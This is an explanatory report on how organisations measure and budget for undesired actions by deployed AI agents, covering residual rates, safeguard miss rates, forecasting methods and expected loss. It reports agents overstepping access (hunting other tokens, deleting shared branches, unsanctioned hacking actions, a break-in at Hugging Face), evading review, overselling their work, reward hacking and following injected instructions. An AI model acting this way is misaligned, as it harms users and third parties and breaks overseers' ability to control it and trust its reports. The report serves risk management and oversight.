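# Budgeting for the Undesired Actions That Deployed AI Agents Are Known to Take

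## What a residual rate is and why organisations plan for one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on other systems, often many in a row, without a person picking each step. An organisation deploys an agent when it lets the agent work on things people rely on, such as the company's code, customer records or payments. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, which stays on the screen until a reader acts on it, an agent's mistake has usually taken effect by the time anyone reads about it. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, the computer-systems researcher Kostis Kaffes notes that actions such as editing a database, sending an email or starting a card payment are not necessarily reversible. He writes that people make mistakes too, but he worries about agents making them quietly, quickly and at scale, because an organisation may take hours or days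 to notice.

An *undesired action* is anything an agent does that its user or operator did not authorise or would not have wanted, whatever the cause. No available method eliminates these actions. An organisation that deploys agents therefore needs to plan for losses, much as a shop plans for theft. The plan is a budget that covers how much failure to accept, what it will cost, who pays, and when to stop the agent.

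### Where undesired actions come from

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its auto mode, a second model stands in for the user and approves or blocks what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

Overeager behaviour is help that goes too far. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. An honest mistake happens when the agent misunderstands what its action will affect. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, though it could have belonged to someone else. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the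 agent reads. For example, a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent follows it. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. An invented example is an agent that switches off logging to hide work nobody asked for. As of June 2026, Anthropic said it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for this.

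Overeager behaviour can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. In one incident from Anthropic's own log, an agent deleted shared branches of code because of a "misinterpreted instruction", and Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness. The label hardly affects the cost of the incident, since a deleted branch takes the same work to restore either way. The cause matters more for forecasting. Overeager behaviour and honest mistakes arise from ordinary work, so last quarter's count is some guide to the next. Past counts are a less reliable guide to injections, because attackers choose when to attack, and to misalignment, because a misaligned model might behave well while the organisation is counting.

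### The rate and its denominator

Safeguards stop some undesired actions before they take effect. The *residual rate* is the frequency of those that still take effect after all safeguards have worked, stated per action, per task or per session (one continuous run of the agent's work). The *miss rate* belongs to a single check, and is the share of undesired actions which that check lets through. With one check in place, the two relate like this:

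residual rate = rate of attempted undesired actions × miss rate

Suppose an agent attempts an undesired action once in 1,000 actions and the check misses 10 per cent of these attempts. The residual rate is then 1 in 10,000 actions. The 10 per cent miss rate sounds much worse than the residual rate, although both describe the same agent.

The denominator can mislead just as badly. If a session has 100 actions, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100, or about 0.00995. So 1 in 10,000 actions is roughly 1 in 100 sessions. An organisation that runs 1,000 such sessions a month should expect about ten undesired actions a month. (The session figure assumes that failures fall independently. If they bunch together, fewer sessions go wrong, but those go wrong several times over, and the expected count stays at ten.)

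Anyone comparing published failure rates for agents needs to know what each rate measures. If sessions have 20 actions each, a supplier quoting 1 in 10,000 per action and another quoting 1 in 500 per session could be describing equally reliable agents. The rate also depends on which actions are counted. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets file reads and searches through without a check because they cannot modify anything. If 80 of the 100 actions in a session are reads and searches, and all the failures occur among the other 20, a rate of 1 in 10,000 across all actions is 1 in 2,000 among the actions that can change something.

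### Why the rate is not zero

Language models generate each step from probabilities learned from data, so a bad step can be very unlikely and still happen. Michael von Gablenz, head of AI insurance at the German insurer Munich Re, told AFP in March 2026 that the risk of model errors "cannot be fully avoided in any technical way". He sells insurance against those errors, so he has a reason to stress them. Anthropic has a commercial reason to play them down, but it too ends its account of auto mode by encouraging users to "stay aware of residual risk".

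A much better model would still face ambiguous instructions. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The right action depends on what the user meant, which is unclear from the wording. The agent could ask every time, which is Claude Code's default for running commands and changing files. Anthropic found that users accept 93 per cent of these requests and that, over time, they stop paying close attention. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the acceptance rate does not measure how many harmful actions users miss, but the findings suggest that tired approvers, like other checks, miss some.

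Then there is the trade-off inside the checks themselves. A check that blocked everything would miss nothing, and the agent would do no work. Anthropic measured a less extreme version of this on auto mode, using 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real cases of overeager behaviour:

| Check | Legitimate actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
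| Fast filter, then slower review of what it flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review cuts interruptions from 850 to 40 per 10,000 legitimate actions, but it lets through more than twice as many overeager actions as the filter alone. The sample of overeager actions is small, at 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be some way from 17 per cent. However, the slower review cannot lower the miss rate, because it can only release actions that the filter has already held. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but then wrongly counted something the user had said as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

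An organisation can reduce the rate of one particular kind of action to zero by making that action impossible. For example, an agent with no write access to a database cannot delete its records. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment, as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Every such restriction also stops the agent from doing some of the work the organisation wanted it for.

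### What the organisation does with a known rate

A rate measures how often things go wrong, but not how badly. *Severity* is the size of the harm, in money or another stated unit, when an undesired action takes effect. *Expected loss* is the frequency of undesired actions over a stated period multiplied by their average severity. The organisation above has ten undesired actions a month, or 120 a year. If the average one costs $200 to put right, its expected loss is $24,000 a year.

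Some years will be worse than that. *Unexpected loss* is the amount by which losses in a bad year could exceed the expected loss, up to a stated level of confidence. If the organisation estimates that in 99 years out of 100 its losses would stay under $300,000, its unexpected loss at that level is $276,000. This gap can be wide for agents because their mistakes can repeat. Munich Re describes AI as systematic as well as probabilistic, because a system keeps making the same mistake until someone identifies and corrects it. An agent that misreads the refund policy and applies that reading to every customer for three days before anybody notices could lose the organisation far more than the $24,000 lost to 120 unrelated mistakes at $200 each.

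*Risk appetite* is the kind and amount of risk that an organisation's leadership has decided to accept. For example, a board might accept $50,000 a year in mistaken refunds but refuse any leak of customer records, in which case the agent that issues refunds should probably not have access to the full records.

Once an organisation knows its residual rate and its risk appetite, it can reduce the rate further with more checks or narrower permissions, bear the loss itself (a *retained loss*), pass the loss on to an insurer or a contract partner, or decline to deploy the agent. Most will combine these options, task by task. Anthropic's advice on auto mode also varies by case. It treats the 17 per cent miss rate as a large improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all permission requests, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic does not offer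 auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Two industries that already do this

Banks and shops have long accepted a known rate of failure, publicly and with fairly good numbers, although doing so can sound like negligence.

Fraud losses on UK-issued cards came to £594.9 million in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body. That is about 3.78 million cases at an average of £158, so the total is a frequency multiplied by a severity. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in 2025, when the number of cases rose by 11 per cent but losses hardly changed because the average case was smaller. Losses were about 5.7p for every £100 spent, and the card business kept running with losses between 5.7p and 8.4p per £100 from 2016 to 2025. The industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted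 unauthorised fraud, a category that also includes cheques and remote banking. In the terms used here, its checks have a miss rate of 30 per cent by value.

In the United States, debit card fees include an allowance for fraud. When a customer pays by debit card, the merchant's side pays the card issuer an interchange fee, which federal rules cap for large issuers. In 2023 the basic cap was 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase. The Federal Reserve Board based the percentage part on issuers' fraud losses, according to *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (Federal Register, 2023). Despite this allowance, debit fraud rose from 7.8 basis points of transaction value in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, or $17.63 per $10,000, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. Cardholders' share of the losses also rose, from less than 1.8 per cent in 2011 to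 21.8 per cent in 2023.

Retailers call their version shrink, the stock they lose through theft, damage and error. The National Retail Federation's *Shrink Accounted for Over $112 Billion in Industry Losses in 2022* (2023) gives an average rate of 1.6 per cent of sales for American retailers in fiscal 2022. Target's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for fiscal 2025 shows how one company plans for shrink. Target, a chain of nearly 2,000 stores, reduces the recorded value of its inventory by an estimate based on past losses, then corrects the estimate when staff count the stock, generally once a year at each location. A 10 per cent change in the year-end reserve would move its costs by about $110 million, which implies a reserve of about $1.1 billion. Target kept reducing shrink while budgeting for it, and reported that the rate had returned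 to pre-pandemic levels during the year. For some other risks, including injury claims by staff, it bears a substantial portion of the losses itself and buys stop-loss cover, insurance that pays once losses pass a set amount.

These cases are better evidence for the method than for any particular figure for agents. Target has years of counts to support its estimate and says they have shown it to be reasonably accurate. Few organisations have a comparable record for an agent, and the underlying model may change before they can build one. Card fraud consists of millions of small losses, and banks refund nearly all British victims, so money mostly repairs the damage. Card fraud also tends to be discovered because cardholders see strange payments and complain, whereas an agent's wrong edit to a record may go unnoticed because no one is watching it.

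### The order of the steps

A budget for undesired actions starts with measurement, because every later step depends on the residual rate and its denominator. The organisation then calculates a yearly expected loss and estimates how much worse a bad year could be. Its leadership compares both figures with its risk appetite and sets the level it will accept. Engineers enforce that level while the agents run, for instance with an error budget (a number of failures allowed in a period, and a rule for what happens when it runs out). Accountants record the losses that have already arisen, some of them as provisions, which are liabilities of uncertain cost or timing. Contracts divide the losses between developer, deployer and customer, and insurance can cover some of the rare, large ones. The terms of both depend on the earlier figures, but the organisation needs both in place before the agent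 starts work. The expected loss and the steps that rely on it leave out harm that has no price, because the calculation requires an average severity in money.

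## Measuring the rate

The residual rate is the rate of attempted undesired actions multiplied by the miss rate of the checks. Developers often publish only the miss rate, because they can measure it on a fixed collection of bad actions without knowing how common those actions are. An organisation cannot budget with the miss rate alone. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, misses 17 per cent of overeager actions. If 1 in every 1,000 actions it checks is overeager, about 1 in every 5,900 checked actions is overeager and gets through. If 1 in every 100,000 is overeager, the figure is about 1 in 590,000. Anthropic gives no attempt rate, and a single rate would be of limited use, since an agent tidying shared servers has far more opportunity to overreach than one writing a test.

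The formula also assumes that the check covers every action. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review those edits in version control. Mistakes in these edits add directly to the residual rate, so the organisation has to count them separately.

When a second check follows the first, the rate of undesired actions that get through is also multiplied by the second check's miss rate on the actions that the first let through. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were unrelated, but 5 per cent if the second missed half of what the first missed. Errors are likely to be related when both checks read the same conversation, since a second model could easily mistake the same words from the user for permission.

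### Counting failures in real work

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4, to find the points where a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, or 0.78 per session. In 90.5 per cent of them, the developer lost only effort and trust. The agent damaged code, settings or outside systems in 1,372 episodes, or one for every 15 sessions. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes, or one for every 1,870 sessions. In some of those 11, the agent published a release without confirmation or deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to version control.

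All three rates describe the same agents in the same sessions. An organisation that counts every correction will record almost 1,500 times as many failures as one that counts only hard-to-reverse damage, so anyone setting a budget has to state which kind of failure it covers.

Few organisations can pay people to read 20,000 transcripts, so counts of this size usually rely on a language model as judge, and the judge makes mistakes of its own. Let p be the true share of sessions with a failure, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of clean sessions that it wrongly flags. Then:

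measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 0.5 per cent, and the judge catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean sessions. It will report a rate of 1.4 per cent, nearly three times the true rate, and about seven in ten of the sessions it flags will be clean. False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Tang and colleagues ran a second pass to remove claims that the transcript did not support, which removed 46 per cent of the first pass's findings. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93 per cent. The model was much weaker at grading damage, agreeing with the experts on only 64 of 100 episodes, so the count of 11 could be well off.

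Part of the data comes from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of about 6,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. A different judge, Claude Opus 5, searched 8,600 transcripts, some from SWE-chat and the rest from a research group's own coding work, for two behaviours. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens or skips a review of its work without the user's permission. In overselling, it reports the work as more complete or better tested than it is. The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. For each severe case, a second model (GPT-5.6 Sol) made the strongest argument it could that the behaviour had not occurred, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9 per cent of SWE-chat sessions, and severe overselling in 1.8 per cent.

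SWE-chat contains 355,000 tool calls (single operations by an agent, such as running a command), or about 59 per session. If each affected session has just one severe evasion, a rate of 1.9 per cent of sessions equals roughly one severe evasion per 3,100 tool calls.

These rates may not transfer well to other organisations. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasions, possibly because that user had given the agent explicit review rules to break. Without that user, the rate would be nearer 1 per cent. But many of the other sessions had no review to evade, so an organisation that reviews everything could see a higher rate. The judge also lowered the measured rate by classifying doubtful cases as not severe and by having difficulty detecting steps that an agent had left out without saying so.

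OpenAI runs a monitoring model over the coding agents that its staff use. By March 2026 it had covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. That is at most one moderate alert in 10,000 runs, compared with 190 severe evasions in 10,000 SWE-chat sessions. OpenAI's agents might behave better, or the gap could come from different severity thresholds, different definitions of a run, or OpenAI's monitor missing more. Running one judge over both sets of transcripts would show how much of the gap comes from the agents' behavior.

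Tests with the safeguards off indicate the attempt rate. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to an open-source project, and the maintainer refused it.

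The overall rate was 8 per cent of runs, but it differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs also affected each other, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so a deploying organisation should not use 8 per cent as its own attempt rate.

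| Measurement | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions | 17% let through | Miss rate |
| Tang and colleagues, 20,574 sessions | One damaging episode per 15 sessions | Residual rate, where a developer objected |
| Judge model on SWE-chat sessions | 1.9% severe evasion, 1.8% severe overselling | Residual rate for two behaviours |
| OpenAI's internal monitor, tens of millions of runs | About 1,000 moderate alerts | Alerts, including deliberate tests |
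| AISI, 122 runs | Unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | Attempt rate with safeguards off |

### What a small sample can support

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions. If the 52 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate would be about 8 to 30 per cent. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in at least 95 per cent of repeated samples.) With one attempt per 1,000 actions, the residual rate could be between 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 3,300. For the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in Tang and colleagues' data, a similar calculation gives a range of 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 1,000 sessions.

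Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they are not a random sample. Actions that nobody noticed are missing, and if those are also harder for the check to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17 per cent. An independent test of auto mode on ambiguous requests, from April 2026, found a far higher miss rate. Anthropic also tried 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, of which auto mode missed 5.7 per cent, with an interval of about 4.3 to 7.3 per cent. That figure is more precise, but the artificial attempts may be easier or harder to recognise than the cases that arise in real work.

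Many tests produce no failures, but the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p, which is about 3/n for small p because ln(0.05) ≈ −3. After 300 tasks without a failure, an organisation can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100. The five models that took no unsanctioned actions in AISI's 44 runs could still, as a group, have a rate of up to about 7 per cent.

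Confirming that a failure rate is low takes a very large sample. Showing that it is below 1 in 5 million takes about 15 million tasks with no failures, or about 24 million with one failure. An organisation that runs 1,000 tasks a month would need 1,250 years to reach 15 million.

Simulation is a faster way to test an agent. Nubank, a digital bank, runs new versions of its customer-service agents through simulated conversations before releasing them to customers, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes. A batch with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below 3 per cent, and running 15 million conversations at ten minutes a batch would take nearly three years. Small batches can still catch a broken version, and Nubank's found failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But tools that would have changed real records returned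 made-up responses instead, so the simulation could not show how the agent's actions would have affected those records.

OpenAI's monitor raised no highest-level alerts in at least 10 million runs, so by the 3/n rule the rate of such alerts is below about 1 in 3.3 million. The rate of actions that warrant one could be higher, because the monitor may miss some. If it missed nine out of ten, the limit on the actions themselves would be about 1 in 330,000. If it could not recognise them at all, OpenAI could not infer anything about their rate from the absence of alerts.

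The rule also requires independent tasks, but agents' failures tend to cluster. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a failure, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.6 per cent after a session without a failure. If each session depended only on the one before it, and that strongly, 1,000 sessions would estimate the rate about as precisely as 690 independent ones. Failures are also linked across agents that share a model, because a flaw in the model affects all of them.

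### Forecasting the rate before release

Specially written tests may not resemble ordinary work, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to avoid both problems at OpenAI by reusing real ChatGPT conversations. They took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and a grading model counted the misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

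Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. An error in the rate changes the expected loss by the same factor, so if the forecast is off by a factor of five, an expected loss of $24,000 could turn out to be $4,800 or $120,000. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without properly doing the task. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

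For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. However, it was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This suggests that an organisation can often use its last count as a forecast, but should consider a simulation when it changes models, since it cannot know beforehand which rates will change.

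The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, and such differences are probably harder to avoid with agents. An agent's next step depends on the current state of files, databases and websites, which a simulation has to reproduce or imitate. The main results come from ChatGPT and leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Williams and colleagues also tried simulated tools on OpenAI's internal agents and found the approach promising, but they still describe realistic tool use as a central challenge.

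### Extrapolating to rare failures

Direct counting becomes impractical for very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent, which is what the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour. Measuring rarer failures requires inferring their frequency from tests in which they hardly appear.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure the rate of rare behaviours. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. Sampling many answers to the same query gives an estimate of its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the behaviour, which can be above zero even when the first answer was fine. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and Jones and colleagues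 found that these top probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log Q(n)). Among the riskiest queries, this score rises in a nearly straight line against log n, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. In the invented example below, an organisation has measured the first two rows and extrapolates the other two, using a factor of 0.75:

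| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

The organisation might never see the behaviour in 1,000 queries, but it should still expect about one query in 100,000 to have at least a 2 per cent chance of producing it.

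Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for that kind of forecast, the share was 72 per cent, and the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. They never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, and the test queries always came from the same source as the later ones. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it does as an agent halfway through a task.

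Later work has tried to make such estimates cheaper. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) keeps the two stages, with a more efficient way of estimating the risk of each query, followed by a forecast for queries that the model has not yet received. Other methods split a rare event into a chain of commoner ones:

P(rare event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

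Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. Their method keeps the prompts that gave the longest answers, generates variations on them, keeps the worst of those, and repeats. Suppose it keeps one in ten at each of five steps, and 20 of the last 100 prompts then reach the length that counts as a failure. The estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or 2 in a million, from about 600 evaluations. Direct sampling would need 500,000 on average to find a single case. However, the prompts come from a mathematical recipe instead of from users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Their figures are suitable for comparing models but not for budgeting.

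*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single answer. As the model writes, the method shifts sampling effort towards partial answers that look more likely to end in failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that a fixed method can forecast its worst risks more accurately. A finance department might reasonably prefer such a model to one with a slightly lower failure rate that nobody can forecast.

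*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates of a failure rate can miss real failures, while overestimates can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. It proposes a scoring rule that lets users choose how much more heavily to penalise one error than the other. An organisation setting money aside for failures would probably penalise underestimates more.

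So far these methods mostly deal with single answers, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps that depend on each other, on systems that change as it works. Even where the methods perform well, their forecasts are often off by a factor of ten. Such forecasts can help an organisation decide whether an agent needs narrower permissions, but they are too rough for a precise budget figure.

### When a measured rate goes out of date

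A measured rate applies only to a particular model, mix of tasks and period. Tang and colleagues found that failures per user message fell by about 0.008 a month between February 2025 and April 2026. That is fast relative to the averages, which were 0.132 for agents inside code editors and 0.051 for command-line agents. Part of the fall may reflect a shift towards command-line agents. Over the same months, a growing share of the failures involved agents breaking instructions or falsely reporting their progress. An organisation still using a rate from early 2025 would probably overestimate the total number of failures and could be wrong about which kinds to expect.

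A model update is a reason to measure the rate again, but rates also change between updates. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when the next model arrived, although some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. New tasks and permissions are also reasons to measure again. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

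Frequent model updates also limit how low a rate an organisation can demonstrate. If an organisation runs 1,000 sessions a month and its supplier replaces the model every three months, it will have at most 3,000 clean sessions before the count restarts. By the 3/n rule, that supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 sessions. Results from the old model are still some guide to the new one, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement.

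Unreported failures make the recorded rate too low. Tang and colleagues could not count failures that developers fixed without comment, and they expect small coding errors to go unmentioned more often than broken instructions. If staff report half of the failures they notice, the true rate is at least twice the recorded one. The share they report can also fall as they get used to the agent, which would look like an improvement. An organisation can check for this by having someone read a random sample of sessions in full. It can also plant known failures and count how many its monitoring catches, to estimate the miss rate directly.

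Attackers are the hardest case, because they choose when to act and can repeat whatever works. A year without a successful prompt injection may mean that the checks are good, or that nobody has seriously tried. The 3/n rule does not help here, since it holds only if future tasks resemble past ones, and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt to the model. An organisation would do better to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and work out what the agent's permissions would let the attacker do.

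## From a rate to a yearly loss

A residual rate becomes a sum of money in a few steps. The organisation sorts its agent's undesired actions into classes and multiplies the rate for each class by the number of tasks in a year, which gives a yearly frequency. It multiplies each frequency by the average cost of one such action, then adds up the results:

expected loss = sum over all classes of (tasks per year × residual rate × average severity)

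Insurers can start from the same calculation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) bases the price of insuring an AI agent on severity × probability × usage, then adjusts it for the agent's design and the sector it works in.

The example from here on is a hypothetical refund agent with made-up figures. It handles 1,000,000 refund tasks a year and saves its company $1.5 million.

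| Class | Residual rate | Times a year | Cost each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 1 in 500 | 2,000 | $40 | $80,000 |
| Disclosure of another customer's records | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Deletion of the billing database | 1 in 5 million | 0.2 | $3 million | $600,000 |
| Total | | | | $730,000 |

On average, the agent saves $1.50 and loses 73 cents per task. Deletions make up 82 per cent of the expected loss, although only about one failure in 10,000 is a deletion. A company that tracked its agent's overall error rate would be tracking almost entirely wrong refunds.

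### Drawing the classes

The cause of a failure is a poor guide to its cost. *Who Pays for the Model's Mistake*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of an agent that books the wrong flight. This mistake costs almost nothing if someone notices within the 24-hour cancellation window, but the full fare if they notice two days later. The two cases therefore belong in different classes when calculating the yearly loss.

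Classes also need to reflect what the agent can access. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) works through a constructed case in which a coding agent repairs some date-handling code and then updates a live database. In the first eight of its ten steps, the agent only reads files, edits code that is easy to restore and runs tests, and the estimated chance of a loss stays below 6 per cent. It jumps to about 23 per cent when the agent updates the database. If only some refund tasks give the agent write access to the billing database, the company should count those tasks separately, because its deletion risk will grow with their number and not with the total number of refund tasks.

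Many failures do no harm, and the sum has to allow for that. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, splits the expected loss per task into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity, given both

Suppose the refund agent tries to delete the database once in 500,000 tasks, and its safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. Multiplying the first two factors, 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 10, gives the residual rate in the table, 1 in 5 million. Srivastava presents the formula as an accounting identity, not a tested forecasting model, so its result is only as accurate as the three estimates used.

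A company can easily count one chain of events twice in the sum. An agent might open the wrong customer's account, read out the details and then issue a refund to the wrong person. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) counts severity once, at the final consequence of a chain, instead of adding up every disturbance leading to it. The company could likewise record this case as one disclosure, with the lost refund included in the disclosure's cost.

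### Pricing one failure

Common failures leave plenty of records, so the company can price them from its own accounts. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a formula for this. The two economists work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, and they borrow from the way banks estimate losses on bad loans:

severity = size of the harm × (1 − P(noticed in time) × P(repaired, once noticed))

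Suppose the average wrong refund is $100, and staff notice 75 per cent of wrong refunds in time and recover the money in 80 per cent of those cases. They then recover 60 per cent of the money overall, so the average loss per wrong refund is $40, as shown in the table.

The cost of a disclosure comes from staff time and fees rather than a lost payment. The $5,000 could include $2,500 to investigate what the agent revealed, $2,000 for legal advice, and $500 to notify and compensate the customer. The cost of the deletion could include $400,000 to rebuild the database, $500,000 in credits to customers who received wrong bills, and $2.1 million in invoices that the company can no longer collect.

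The company has probably never lost its billing database, so it has to get that last estimate from elsewhere. Trout and colleagues suggest using the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI, since a data breach costs much the same whoever caused it. They also suggest red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, to find out how bad the worst case could be. Public databases of AI incidents are less useful because they rarely if ever give exact costs. Xu and colleagues used 31 public cases to set the scale of their dollar figures, but warn against treating the results as final insurance rates because there are no closed insurance claims to check them against.

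Estimates of severity tend to cover the direct damage and miss the costs that follow from it. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) separates an organisation's own lost productivity from fines and court judgments, which arise only some of the time. In its example of a biased ranking system, the most likely productivity loss is $4,000. The most likely fine or judgment is $8,000, with an 80 per cent chance of arising, which adds $6,400 to the estimate. Leaving out fines and judgments would omit more than half of the estimated cost.

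Investigation can be expensive too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the outside investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI gave them free. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the response also involved outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and a full rebuild of the affected computing cluster. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

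Stopping the refund agent would cost its company about $29,000 a week in lost savings, so stopping it for a four-week investigation would add $115,000 to the cost of a deletion. Smaller costs are also left out. The $40 excludes the time staff spend chasing wrong refunds and the credits that support staff give angry customers without recording why. The $5,000 for a disclosure covers only the company's costs, not the harm to the customer whose records the agent revealed.

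### Why the total is not a forecast

The $730,000 is an average that includes a fifth of the cost of a database deletion, so no single year will cost close to that amount. In any given year, the company will either have a deletion and pay $3 million, or not have one and pay about $130,000 for the other two classes.

If deletions happen independently and at a steady average of λ a year, the number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution:

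P(k deletions) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 0.2, the chance of no deletions is e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. The chance of exactly one is about 16 per cent, and the chance of two or more is just under 2 per cent.

The more common classes vary much less from year to year. The company expects 2,000 independent wrong refunds a year, so their total cost should be within several thousand dollars of $80,000 in most years. Disclosures vary more. The company should usually see between 4 and 17 a year, costing $20,000 to $85,000. It could budget for both classes from last year's accounts.

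Last year's accounts are a poor guide to the cost of deletions. The company has a 37 per cent chance of going five years without one, and by then $130,000 a year would look like a well-established cost. Its finance department could reasonably question setting aside money for a loss that has never happened.

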